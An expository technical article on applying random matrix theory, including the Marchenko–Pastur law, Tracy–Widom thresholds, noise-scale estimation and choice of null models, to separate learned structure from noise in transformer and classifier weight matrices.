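# Random matrix theory as a baseline for telling learned structure from noise in neural network weights

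## Weight matrices, singular values and the idea of a noise baseline

Random matrix theory is the study of large matrices whose entries are random numbers. It applies to neural networks because most of what a network learns is stored in matrices, and those matrices are random when training begins. The theory predicts in some detail what a purely random matrix looks like, so a researcher can look for where a trained matrix differs from that prediction. The comparison needs only the weights, so the researcher doesn't have to run the model or have access to its training data.

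### Weight matrices in a transformer

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input vector (a list of numbers) by a weight matrix (a grid of numbers), so each entry in the result is a weighted sum of the inputs. The layer usually applies a simple nonlinear function to this result before passing it on. Training adjusts the weights.

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, repeats one block many times, with the same few kinds of matrix in every block. The matrix names used here follow *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024). The attention half of a block moves information between positions in the text. Its query and key matrices turn the vector at each position into two vectors, a query and a key, and the match between one position's query and another's key sets how much the first position takes from the second. The value matrix produces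 the content that is passed between positions, and the attention-output matrix converts the result back to the model's main format. The feed-forward half then processes each position separately. An up projection widens the vector, a nonlinear function acts on it, and a down projection narrows it again. Some models, such as Llama, also have a gate projection, whose output multiplies that of the up projection entry by entry.

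The residual stream is the vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds its output to. The idea comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because the layers share this stream, directions in the matrices of different layers can lie in the same space.

These matrices are large, and not all of them are square. Going by the dimensions in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026), the query matrix in LLaMA-3-8B is 4,096 by 4,096, but the key and value matrices have only 1,024 rows because groups of query heads share them. This difference in shape strongly affects what noise looks like.

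### Singular values and singular vectors

The entries of a matrix, taken one at a time, tell a reader very little. The singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix in terms of directions instead:

$$W = USV^T = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

The vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are perpendicular input directions of length one. The matrix sends each $v_i$ to an output direction $u_i$, scaled by the factor $s_i$, and the output directions are also perpendicular to each other. The factors $s_i$ are the singular values, which are never negative and are listed from largest to smallest. The $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the singular vectors. The set of singular values is the spectrum of the matrix.

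A small case shows all of this:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ 4 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Feed in the vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and out comes (10, 0). Feed in the perpendicular vector (0.8, −0.6) and out comes (0, 5). So the singular values are 10 and 5, and the matrix splits into two pieces:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 4 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

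Setting the smaller singular value to zero deletes the second piece. The matrix then sends any vector along (0.8, −0.6) to zero and treats the other direction as before. Doing this to a real model and measuring the change in its performance is called an ablation. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries (100 + 25 = 125), so the first direction holds 80% of the total. In this example the output directions coincide with the coordinate axes, but in a trained network a singular vector usually mixes hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

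Any matrix can be decomposed this way. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random numbers still has a strongest direction, a second strongest and so on, but these directions mean nothing. A large singular value is therefore not evidence of learning until we know how large the singular values of a random matrix would be. The random matrix used for this comparison is called the null model.

A network can store more features than it has dimensions by representing them as directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, so they cannot match these directions one for one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data. Sparse features made the extra storage possible, but the features interfered with one another.

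### Signal plus noise

Nearly all work in this area starts from one equation:

$$W = W_{\text{signal}} + W_{\text{noise}}$$

*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) states the usual assumptions that the entries of the noise matrix are independent draws from a single distribution with mean zero and finite variance, and that the signal matrix holds the information the network uses for its predictions. Most authors also assume that the signal has low rank, meaning that it consists of only a few directions.

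This model is appealing because weights start out random and training adds structure. It also seems to fit the data in simple cases. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) examines a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. Before training, the singular values of the second hidden layer followed the Marchenko–Pastur law, the distribution that theory gives for pure noise. After training, most of them still followed a slightly modified version of that curve, but a group of larger singular values had appeared that was absent from the random control. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow interpret the weights as a random bulk left over from initialization plus a low-rank contribution.

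The equation is meaningful only with its assumptions, because one could subtract any random matrix from $W$ and call the remainder the signal. $W_{\text{noise}}$ is also not the same as the initial weights. Regularization shrinks weights during training, and the random choice of examples at each step scatters them, so the noise in a trained matrix can differ from the noise it started with. Because some of Llama's matrices were strongly regularized, Staats and colleagues set the noise level from the variance of each trained matrix. If the initial weights were saved, as for the Pythia models, one can subtract them directly. This gives the change made by training, which may itself be partly noise.

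### Distinguishable, changed, needed

Papers on this subject tend to slide between three different claims about a singular direction:

- It is statistically distinguishable from noise. The null model would very rarely produce such a singular value or singular vector.
- Training changed it. The direction was absent or different at initialization.
- The model needs it. Performance on some task drops when the direction is gone.

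In an ordinary image classifier, all three may hold for the few largest singular values, which is how people come to confuse them. In other cases, including realistic ones, only some of the three hold.

A model can depend on directions that training never changed. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues compare two small image classifiers, one trained normally and one trained with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. When they removed singular values making up 80% of the total in those two layers, the normal network still reached 50%, while the frozen one fell to random guessing. Its first two layers were pure noise, but the later layers had learned to work with that particular noise.

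Learned weights can also look random. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a student network that learns to imitate a teacher network with random weights. If the student has the same architecture and imitates the teacher perfectly, comparing its weights with a random matrix reveals no structure, even though all of them were learned. Memorization is a less artificial example. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, shuffled some of the training labels and found that networks stored the wrong labels mainly in intermediate singular values, whose vectors look random. Whether those directions were useful depended on the task. They were necessary for reproducing the training labels, but when 40% of the labels were shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values raised accuracy on new images by as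 much as 2.5%.

The reverse error is also possible. If the initial weights have variances that differ from row to row, a comparison with equal-variance noise can flag a departure before training starts, because the null model was badly chosen.

Some published wording is too strong. The abstract of *Random matrix theory analysis of neural network weight matrices* argues that the comparison "allows locating learned information in the weights", and Staats and colleagues write that they locate critical components of the transformer "solely by examining the trained weight matrices". Their ablations support this, but the frozen layers in the same paper are a counterexample to the general claim. Dewage and colleagues are more careful, treating the split as a diagnostic proxy and saying that it does not prove the remainder is noise.

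### Conventions

From here on, $W$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, with $n \ge m$. We transpose any matrix that is wider than it is tall, which swaps the input and output vectors but doesn't change the singular values. The aspect ratio $q = m/n$ is between 0 and 1. The noise entries have standard deviation $\sigma$, and we measure singular values in units of the noise scale, $\sigma\sqrt{n}$.

The key matrix of LLaMA-3-8B has $n = 4{,}096$, $m = 1{,}024$ and $q = 1/4$. An illustrative noise standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.02$ gives a noise scale of $\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.02 \times 64 = 1.28$. Dividing by this scale turns a raw singular value of 3.2 into 2.5. In these units, the singular values of a pure noise matrix of the same shape run from about $1-\sqrt{q} = 0.5$ to $1+\sqrt{q} = 1.5$, whatever the value of $\sigma$.

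Readers of the original papers will need to convert between conventions. Many of the papers use the eigenvalues of $W^TW$, which are the squares of the singular values, and some invert the aspect ratio, so that it is at least 1. Nishikawa and colleagues introduce $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the entries but write the limits of the noise as $\sigma(1 \pm \sqrt{q})$, which is correct only if $\sigma$ already includes the factor $\sqrt{n}$.

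### From nuclei to networks

The idea of using a random matrix as a baseline comes from nuclear physics. Experiments with slow neutrons had revealed long series of narrow resonances in heavy nuclei. In thorium they lay about 20 electronvolts apart, whereas a model of independently moving particles implied gaps of several hundred thousand electronvolts. The matrix that determines these energy levels was unknown. According to *Random Matrices and Chaos in Nuclear Physics* (Weidenmüller and Mitchell, 2008), Eugene Wigner replaced it with an ensemble of random matrices and studied statistics such as the gaps between neighbouring levels, rather than trying to predict individual levels. *Random Matrix Theories in Quantum Physics* (Guhr, Müller–Groeling and Weidenmüller, 1997) shows that 1,726 measured gaps closely follow a predicted curve with no adjustable parameters.

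If a nucleus's energy levels match the random prediction, and nothing else is known about the nucleus, the levels contain no information beyond their average spacing. Only a mismatch points to something specific about that nucleus. Thamm and colleagues apply this reasoning to network weights and call it the "zero information hypothesis".

Researchers applied the same idea to finance in the late 1990s. Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues (1999), in *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, computed the correlations between 406 American stocks over 1,309 trading days and compared the eigenvalues with those of unrelated random series. When they fitted the noise variance to the data, the formula for random series accounted for 94% of the eigenvalues. The largest was 25 times the predicted maximum and corresponded to the market moving as a whole. Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues (2001),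 in *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data*, found that many of the other eigenvalues outside the random prediction corresponded to recognizable business sectors, and that the strongest of them persisted from one period to the next.

That persistence was an independent check. A single trained network has no close equivalent, because there is no second period to compare. More fundamentally, noise in stock correlations is measurement error, which an investor can discard without losing anything. The random part of a weight matrix, however, was present throughout training, and the rest of the network may have come to depend on it, as in the frozen-layer experiment.

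Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, applied random matrix theory to trained weights on a large scale, using published image models and small networks of their own. In small or older networks, they found the pattern the signal-plus-noise model predicts, a random bulk with a few large eigenvalues separate from it. In nearly every large modern network, they found a long tail instead, with no eigenvalue size that divides signal from noise. If they are right, the signal-plus-noise model doesn't fit the large networks people care about most.

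Starting in 2022, the Leipzig physicists Matthias Thamm, Max Staats and Bernd Rosenow argued for something closer to the simple picture. (Rosenow had co-authored the 2001 stock market study.) They found that most singular values and vectors of image classifiers were statistically random, and in most of the networks they examined they did not find the power-law tails that Martin and Mahoney had described. In 2024 they studied the transformers BERT, Pythia and Llama. Dewage and colleagues extended the comparison to the attention matrices of eleven pretrained models in 2026.

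Results for transformers conflict. Staats and colleagues found no significant outliers (singular values beyond the limit for noise) in the attention-output matrix they examined from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. For the closely related LLaMA-3-8B, Dewage and colleagues count an average of 1,490 outliers per layer in the same kind of matrix, out of 4,096 singular values. The models seem unlikely to differ by that much. The two groups estimate the noise scale differently, one from the variance of all the entries and the other from the median squared singular value, and a lower estimate means that more singular values are counted as signal.

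## The spectrum of pure noise and where it ends

A large matrix of independent random numbers has nearly the same spectrum each time one draws it. The histogram of its singular values settles on a fixed curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has a definite beginning and end. To use this law on a trained matrix, a researcher has to know where the curve ends and how to scale it, and most of the difficulty comes from the scaling.

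### The Marchenko–Pastur law

In units of the noise scale $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, the density of singular values is

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\pi q x}\sqrt{(x^2 - x_-^2)(x_+^2 - x^2)}, \qquad x_\pm = 1 \pm \sqrt{q}$$

for $x$ between $x_-$ and $x_+$, and zero elsewhere. The area under $g$ between two values is the fraction of singular values that fall there. The region where $g$ is positive is the bulk, and $x_-$ and $x_+$ are its edges.

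The law holds for independent entries with mean zero and the same finite variance, in the limit where both dimensions grow at a fixed ratio. The entries don't have to be Gaussian. Thamm and colleagues note that weights drawn from a uniform distribution at initialization have the same singular value distribution as Gaussian ones.

In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a mean entry of only $\sigma/20$ adds a constant matrix whose single nonzero singular value is 3.2, well outside the bulk. A few extreme entries can also push the largest singular value past the edge, because it is never smaller than the largest entry, even though finite variance is enough to fix the shape of the bulk. Martin and Mahoney consider entries whose probability density falls off as $1/|x|^{1+\mu}$, and list no edge for $\mu$ below 4.

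### Why noise fills an interval

When a noise matrix multiplies a fixed vector of length one, each of the $n$ output entries has standard deviation $\sigma$, so the output has length close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or 1 in our units. Every singular value would also be close to 1 if the columns were exactly perpendicular, but random columns are only nearly perpendicular. For $n = 4{,}096$, the dot product of two columns scaled to length one is typically about $1/\sqrt{n} = 0.016$ in magnitude.

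But each column overlaps slightly with all $m - 1$ others, and the squares of those overlaps add up to about $m/n = q$. This sum stays the same as the matrix grows, provided $q$ is fixed. The squared singular values therefore have mean 1 and variance $q$, so they can't all converge to a single value.

For Gaussian entries, two simple bounds explain where the edges lie. On average, the largest singular value is at most $\sigma(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{m})$ and the smallest is at least $\sigma(\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{m})$. Dividing these bounds by $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ gives $1 \pm \sqrt{q}$. In a large matrix, the extreme singular values lie very close to these bounds.

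Whether a singular value is unusual therefore depends on the shape of the matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix has as many columns as dimensions, so some combination of the columns nearly cancels. The lower edge is 0, which means that no singular value of a square matrix is too small to be noise. The density reduces to a quarter circle, $g(x) = \sqrt{4 - x^2}/\pi$, which is highest at zero. The key matrix of LLaMA-3-8B is 4,096 by 1,024. A noise matrix of that shape has four times as many dimensions as columns, so no combination comes close to canceling, and the singular values stay between 0.5 and 1.5. Singular values of 0.3 and 1.8 are ordinary in a square noise matrix but far outside the bulk in the key matrix.

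| Shape ($n$ by $m$) | $q$ | Lower edge | Median | Upper edge | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 by 4,096 | 1 | 0 | 0.808 | 2 | 2.002 |
| 4,096 by 2,048 | 1/2 | 0.293 | 0.911 | 1.707 | 1.710 |
| 4,096 by 1,024 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.957 | 1.5 | 1.503 |

### Tracy–Widom fluctuations

The last column of the table allows for finite size. The edge is a limit, and the largest singular value of an actual noise matrix scatters around it. Once centred and rescaled, its square follows the Tracy–Widom distribution. Ke, Ma and Lin (2020), in *Estimation of the number of spiked eigenvalues in a covariance matrix*, turn this into a threshold for squared singular values:

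$$(1+\sqrt{q})^2 + t\, n^{-2/3} q^{-1/6} (1+\sqrt{q})^{4/3}$$

Here $t$ is a quantile of the Tracy–Widom distribution for real matrices, about 0.45 for 90%, 0.98 for 95% and 2.02 for 99%. (The RMTstat package on CRAN, the public archive of R software, has functions for both this distribution and the Marchenko–Pastur law.)

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $q = 1$ and $n^{-2/3} = 1/256$. The squared edge is 4, and the correction at 95% is $0.98 \times 2.52 / 256 \approx 0.0096$, so the threshold is $\sqrt{4.0096} \approx 2.002$. Even for a 512 by 512 matrix, it is only 2.010.

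Without the correction, the edge gives false alarms. The Tracy–Widom distribution puts about 17% of its probability above zero, so roughly one in six pure noise matrices has a singular value beyond the edge. Ke and colleagues added the correction for this reason, and they suggest the 90% quantile for most settings, accepting a 10% chance of counting too many spikes in return for missing fewer. A researcher who scans a whole model needs a stricter threshold, because even at the 95% quantile, about ten of 200 pure noise matrices would show a false outlier.

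The same threshold works for any small number of real outliers. If a matrix contains $K$ spikes strong enough to leave the bulk, its $(K+1)$-th largest singular value behaves almost exactly like the largest one of a pure noise matrix. One can therefore estimate $K$ by counting the singular values above the threshold.

### Estimating the noise scale

All of this assumes that we know $\sigma$, but in a trained matrix we have to estimate it from entries that contain both noise and signal. A 1% error in $\sigma$ moves the edge of a square matrix by 0.02, about eight times the Tracy–Widom correction at $n = 4{,}096$. Most disagreements about how many outliers a matrix has come from different estimates of $\sigma$.

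The quickest way to estimate $\sigma$ is to take the standard deviation of all the entries. This works very well for pure noise, but learned directions inflate the estimate because the squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries. Suppose 40 of the 4,096 directions in a square matrix have singular value 10. The noise contributes about 4,100 to the sum, and the 40 directions contribute 4,000. The estimate of $\sigma$ is then 40% too high, which moves the apparent edge from 2 to 2.8, and every outlier between those values is mistaken for noise. Shuffling the entries doesn't help, because it leaves their variance unchanged. As a rule of thumb, Martin and Mahoney subtract the squares of the outliers from the total, which works well if one already knows which singular values are outliers.

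Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, use the median singular value instead. The median for a square noise matrix with unit noise scale is 0.808, so dividing the observed median by 0.808 gives the noise scale. For the shape of the key matrix, the divisor is 0.957. An observed median of 1.03 in a square matrix, for example, implies a noise scale of about 1.27 and an edge at about 2.55. Making the largest singular value ten times larger does not change the median.

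The median is robust to the strength of the learned directions but not to their number. Gavish and Donoho's guarantee assumes that the signal's rank stays fixed as the matrix grows. If strong learned directions make up 10% of a square matrix, they raise the median, and the estimate comes out about 6% too high. If training has instead shrunk many of the weaker directions, the median and the estimated edge fall, and ordinary singular values start to count as signal. Dewage and colleagues' count of 1,490 outliers per attention-output matrix in LLaMA-3-8B relies on a median-based estimate. Those outliers are more than a third of the spectrum, so the matrix does not fit the model of a few spikes on equal-variance noise, and the count is hard to interpret.

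Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA), the method of Ke and colleagues, replaces the single median with many points:

1. Square the singular values, sort them, and discard the top 20% and the bottom 20%.
2. For each one that remains, compute the value that the Marchenko–Pastur law with $\sigma = 1$ gives at the same rank.
3. Fit a straight line through the origin to the observed values against the theoretical ones. The slope is the estimate of the noise variance.
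4. Apply the Tracy–Widom threshold with this estimate.

Ke and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of spikes, the error in the estimated noise variance shrinks roughly as $1/n$. They give a simulated example with 1,000 observations of 500 variables, 10 spikes and a true noise variance of 2. The common practice of looking for an elbow in the sorted eigenvalues didn't work because there were elbows at 6, 7, 10 and 11. BEMA estimated the variance as 2.04 and correctly found 10 spikes. Even in this easy case, the 2% error in the variance moved the threshold more than five times as far as the Tracy–Widom correction did.

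If more than 20% of the directions carry signal, some of those directions enter the fit. Plotting the points from step 3 helps, because a bad fit is easy to see. When Ke and colleagues gave the variables unequal noise variances, the points no longer lay on a line through the origin, and no choice of $\sigma$ could fix this.

A second version of BEMA assumes that the variances follow a gamma distribution and estimates its mean and spread. The Tracy–Widom formula is no longer reliable in this setting, so the method simulates 500 noise matrices with the fitted variances and uses the 90th percentile of their largest squared singular values as the threshold. In one of the BEMA paper's simulations, with five true spikes and very unequal variances, this version found 4.7 spikes on average, while a competing method, deterministic parallel analysis, found 58.

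Gaussian broadening fits the shape of the histogram. It replaces each singular value with a small bell curve, adds the curves to get a smooth density, and adjusts $\sigma$ until the Marchenko–Pastur curve matches that density. Nishikawa and colleagues set the width of each bell curve to half the distance between the singular values 15 places above and 15 places below. The bell curves are therefore narrow in the middle of the spectrum, where singular values are close together, and wide near the upper edge, where they are farther apart. In a 512 by 512 noise matrix, the top 30 singular values lie within roughly 0.27 of the edge, so the method blurs the edge by more than 0.1. The method also includes outliers in the fit.

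On the first layer of a small image classifier with 1,024 singular values, BEMA gave Nishikawa and colleagues 226 outliers and broadening gave 260. On a layer of another network the order was reversed, with 138 for BEMA and 117 for broadening. (Cutting the matrices at either threshold made little difference to accuracy.)

Thamm and colleagues also smooth the spectrum, but they fit a curve with an additional parameter. They fix the curve's lower end at the smallest observed singular value and fit the upper end and the variance separately. They interpret the additional parameter as the share of the spectrum that still follows the law. The fit is bound to look better, but the upper end is no longer determined by $\sigma$ and $q$. The upper end now describes where the bulk seems to stop, so one can't test the matrix against it in the same way.

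WeightWatcher, an open-source tool for analysing neural network weights, automates a similar fit. *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) describes how the tool rescales the spectrum, estimates the noise variance with a kernel density estimate (another way of smoothing a histogram), and adds a Tracy–Widom correction to the fitted edge. Fixed settings at least stop a researcher from tuning the edge separately for each matrix.

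Fitting the Marchenko–Pastur law doesn't settle where the edge of the noise should be. Martin and Mahoney fitted the same 4,096 by 384 layer, pooled over ten training runs, in two ways. When they placed the edge where the bulk visibly ended, 9 spikes lay above it, but the curve predicted more singular values just below the edge than there were. When they instead matched the density just below the edge, there were 18 spikes. They thought the second fit was more appropriate if the bulk really follows the law, but added that a single run might not show which to choose. In 2018 they considered the best way to automate the choice an open problem.

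These methods all return a number even if the Marchenko–Pastur law doesn't apply. This is a serious limitation because, according to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), which uses WeightWatcher, the layers of trained networks rarely follow the law, whether training went well or badly. *ScreeNOT* (2020) offers an alternative that computes a threshold from the observed spectrum without knowing the noise distribution. However, that threshold is designed to minimize the error in reconstructing the signal rather than to limit the number of false outliers.

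### Why the usual p-value fails

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a natural way to check the fit. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the observed values and that of the theoretical curve. The standard formula then converts this gap into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large.

The formula applies to independent observations and a curve fixed in advance. The singular values of a random matrix are far from independent. They repel one another, so they are spaced much more evenly than independent draws and follow the theoretical curve much more closely. Fitting $\sigma$ to the same data, rather than fixing it in advance, brings the curve closer still.

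To measure the effect, Prakash and Martin generated 1,000 Gaussian matrices of 200 by 784 and compared each spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law at the true noise scale, without fitting any parameters. A valid test would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but all 1,000 were above 0.99. When they instead drew independent values from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, the median p-value was 0.494 and 53 of the 1,000 were below 0.05, close to the 50 expected.

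The problem gets worse for larger matrices because the gap for a Gaussian matrix shrinks almost as fast as $1/m$, while the standard formula allows for gaps of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. As the matrix grows, the p-value for pure noise tends to 1. A p-value of 0.99 is therefore no evidence of an especially good fit, and the test will miss real departures unless they are large.

Simulation fixes this. Prakash and Martin's procedure goes as follows:

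1. Generate $B$ Gaussian matrices of the same shape as the trained one.
2. Put each of them through exactly the same steps as the trained matrix, including the fit of the noise scale, and record the gap.
3. Count the number $b$ of simulated gaps at least as large as the observed one.
4. Report the p-value $(1 + b)/(B + 1)$.

Each matrix counts as one observation, however many singular values it has. With $B = 1{,}000$, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1001. Prakash and Martin tested the procedure on another 1,000 Gaussian matrices and got a median p-value of 0.480, with 54 of the p-values below 0.05.

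They then applied it to the first layer of a small digit classifier at three points in a very long training run, after shuffling the entries. The gap was 1.19% at step 140 and 1.13% at step 66,667, with p-values of 0.112 and 0.941, so neither spectrum differed detectably from noise. At step 10 million, when the network had lost much of its accuracy on new images, the gap was 13.5% and the p-value was the minimum possible, 1/1001. After they removed the outliers and refitted the rest, a gap of 7.6% remained, again with the minimum p-value, so the departure was not confined to a few large singular values. With about 200 singular values, the standard formula gives a 5% rejection threshold of roughly 9.6%, so a test using it would not have detected the departure in this bulk.

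### Checking the pipeline on noise

The same idea gives a useful check that takes a few lines of code: running the entire pipeline, with the same settings, on a few hundred Gaussian matrices of the same shape as the trained matrix. Any outliers it finds in these matrices are false positives. With a 95% threshold, about 5 matrices in 100 should have an outlier, and nearly all of those should have just one.

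This check reveals many errors immediately. For example, the confusion over units mentioned earlier puts $\sigma$ in the formula for the edge instead of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this makes the edge 64 times too low, so about 98% of the singular values of pure noise count as signal. Subtler mistakes, such as a smoothing window that pulls the fitted edge inwards, produce a handful of outliers in almost every matrix. At least one published threshold fails the check.

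A threshold that is too high easily passes a test on pure noise. Someone who inverts the aspect ratio of the key matrix gets an edge at $1 + \sqrt{4} = 3$ instead of 1.5, and will see no false outliers but will also miss many true ones. Running the pipeline again on noise with some strong directions added, as many as one expects to find in the trained matrix, shows whether it recovers them and how much they raise the estimate of $\sigma$.

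Gaussian matrices also can't show what happens when the entries have heavier tails. Prakash and Martin generated another 1,000 matrices for each checkpoint by drawing entries at random from the trained weights, but the p-values they report come from the Gaussian matrices.

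## Choosing the random matrix to compare with

The thresholds in the previous section hold for a matrix whose entries are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. A trained matrix can violate these conditions for reasons that have little to do with learned features. Its entries may have a nonzero mean, some rows may have larger entries than others, or the matrix may be the product of two smaller ones. Whether such a departure shows up as an outlier depends on the random matrix chosen for comparison.

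### Candidate null models

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual initial weights | Every starting value | All effects of training | Which directions did training change? |
| A fresh draw from the initial distribution | Shape and initial scale | The particular starting directions | Does the spectrum differ from that of an untrained matrix? |
| An entry-by-entry shuffle of the trained matrix | Every trained value | The arrangement in rows and columns | Does the arrangement of the entries matter? |
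| A Gaussian matrix of equal variance | Shape and overall size | Everything else | Does the matrix differ from equal-variance noise in any way? |
| A random matrix with the trained row and column scales | The size of each row and column | Patterns among the entries | Is there structure beyond some rows and columns being larger? |
| The same network trained on random labels | Architecture, inputs and optimizer | The link between inputs and labels | Which structure depends on the task? |

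One can test the difference between the final and initial weights instead of the final weights themselves, but weight decay complicates this, as explained below.

A fresh random draw can replace the actual initial weights if only the spectrum is being compared, because large matrices from the same distribution have nearly the same spectrum. Checking whether a particular singular vector was there from the start requires the actual initial weights, which *Pythia* (2023) made public but few developers release. A fresh draw has to use the distribution each matrix was initialized from, which can vary by layer. Pythia's configuration, for example, lists one initialization method for most layers and another for output layers.

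Comparisons with the shuffled matrix and the Gaussian matrix give different results when the entries are unusual, so it's worth running both. If an outlier stands out against the Gaussian matrix but the shuffled matrix has one just as large, the values of the entries alone are enough to explain it.

Researchers at Conjecture compared Pythia matrices from the middle of the network with Gaussian matrices fitted to the same weights. The trained matrices had more singular values near zero and a much longer tail, although the attention-output matrix was closer to the Gaussian. The researchers got a similar-looking spectrum by simulating a residual network with Gaussian weights and 10 to 20 layers, whose overall map is a sum of many products of random matrices. The match is only qualitative, and it is not obvious why a single weight matrix should resemble the map through a whole stack of layers.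 Unequal row scales would also produce more small singular values and a longer tail.

Suppose one row of a 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix has entries three times as large as the rest. That row has length 3 in units of the noise scale, so the matrix must have a singular value of at least 3, even though the row contains no pattern. Shuffling the matrix's entries scatters the large ones and removes the outlier, so a comparison with the shuffled matrix makes the row look like learned structure. To test for structure beyond scale, one can divide each row by its root-mean-square entry, do the same for the columns, repeat until the sizes settle, and then compare the result with the Marchenko–Pastur law as usual. However, this rescaling also weakens any learned direction concentrated in a few rows.

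The random-label network takes more compute than the other controls because it requires a second training run. Outliers that appear with both true and random labels probably come from the inputs or the optimizer. But the control network's weights aren't pure noise, because memorizing the random labels changes them too.

### The centring trap

Take a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose entries have standard deviation 0.02 and mean 0.001. The mean is a twentieth of the standard deviation, so it would be hard to see in a histogram of the entries. As noted earlier, however, a mean of this size adds a constant matrix, which acts as a spike of strength 3.2 ($0.001 \times 4{,}096 = 4.096$, divided by the noise scale of 1.28). Noise inflates it further, and for a square matrix the observed singular value is

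$$3.2 + \frac{1}{3.2} \approx 3.51$$

against an edge of 2. (The next section explains this formula.)

The outlier has a real effect, since the matrix adds the same multiple of the sum of its inputs to every output. It is not a sampling accident, because the average of 16.8 million independent zero-mean entries would typically be only about 0.000005 from zero. But it comes from a single number added to every entry, and a researcher who compares the matrix with zero-mean noise may mistake it for a learned feature.

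Shuffling can lead to a different mistake, because it preserves the mean and the shuffled matrix therefore also has an outlier near 3.51. A threshold set at the largest singular value of the shuffled matrices will miss every learned direction whose singular value is between 2 and 3.51.

The remedy is to subtract the mean before any comparison and report it separately. In a square matrix, a mean below about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ (0.0003 here) is too small to produce an outlier.

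Subtracting the overall mean isn't always enough. If half the rows have mean 0.001 and the other half −0.001, the overall mean is zero, but this pattern of row means has the same singular value as before, 4.096. Here the shuffle does destroy the pattern, so it shows up in the comparison. Whether to call it learned structure or a nuisance depends on what the researcher wants to know.

### What is random after long training

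Many papers describe the bulk of a trained matrix as left over from initialization. For a model trained with weight decay, we can check this with a short calculation. AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, updates each weight by

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,w_t + \text{update}_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The initial weight shrinks by the factor in brackets at every step. After the whole run, the fraction that remains is

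$$s = \prod_t (1 - \eta_t\lambda) \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t \eta_t\Big)$$

Pythia's training ran for 143,000 steps. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026), the first 1,430 steps were warm-up, and the learning rate then fell to 10% of its peak. If the rate rises linearly and then follows the cosine curve in Pythia's configuration, it averages 50% of its peak during warm-up and 55% afterwards. The learning rates over all steps therefore add up to about $715 + 77{,}864 \approx 78{,}600$ times the peak.

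The sources disagree about the weight decay. Wang and colleagues list 0.1, a value that *Straight to Zero* (2025) calls typical for language models, while the configuration table in *Pythia* appears to give 0.01. The difference matters a great deal:

| Model | Peak learning rate | Initial weights left, decay 0.1 | Initial weights left, decay 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.001 | 0.04% | 46% |
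| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0002 | 21% | 85% |

Because the initial weights are public, a researcher can estimate $s$ directly by multiplying the initial and final matrices entry by entry, summing the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared initial entries. For two unrelated matrices of the same scale with four million entries each, the result would be around 0.0005 in magnitude, so 21% is easy to tell from 85%. Updates that happen to point along or against the initial weights would bias the estimate somewhat.

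Even these percentages overstate the role of the initial weights, because variance scales with the square of the weights' size. If the overall size of the matrix hasn't changed, initial weights at 21% of their original strength account for only about 4% of the variance, and at 85% they account for 72%. So the bulk of a matrix in Pythia-1.4B could be mostly initial noise with a decay of 0.01, but not with a decay of 0.1, which would leave almost nothing from initialization in Pythia-70M.

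The rest of the matrix consists of accumulated updates. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that AdamW weights are a moving average of past updates, with a memory of roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. For Pythia-70M at its peak learning rate and a decay of 0.1, that is 10,000 steps. (The formula for $s$ is specific to AdamW. Under a variant called AdamC, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the relevant sum is over the squared learning rate, so warm-up and the last part of training count for even less.)

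An unchanged scale is not evidence that a matrix still contains its original noise. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) reports that the root-mean-square entry of Pythia-1.4B's embedding table, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, was 0.023 at step 16,000 and 0.022 at step 143,000. If the weight decay was 0.1, it had shrunk the step-16,000 weights to about 28% of their size by the end, and updates had made up the difference.

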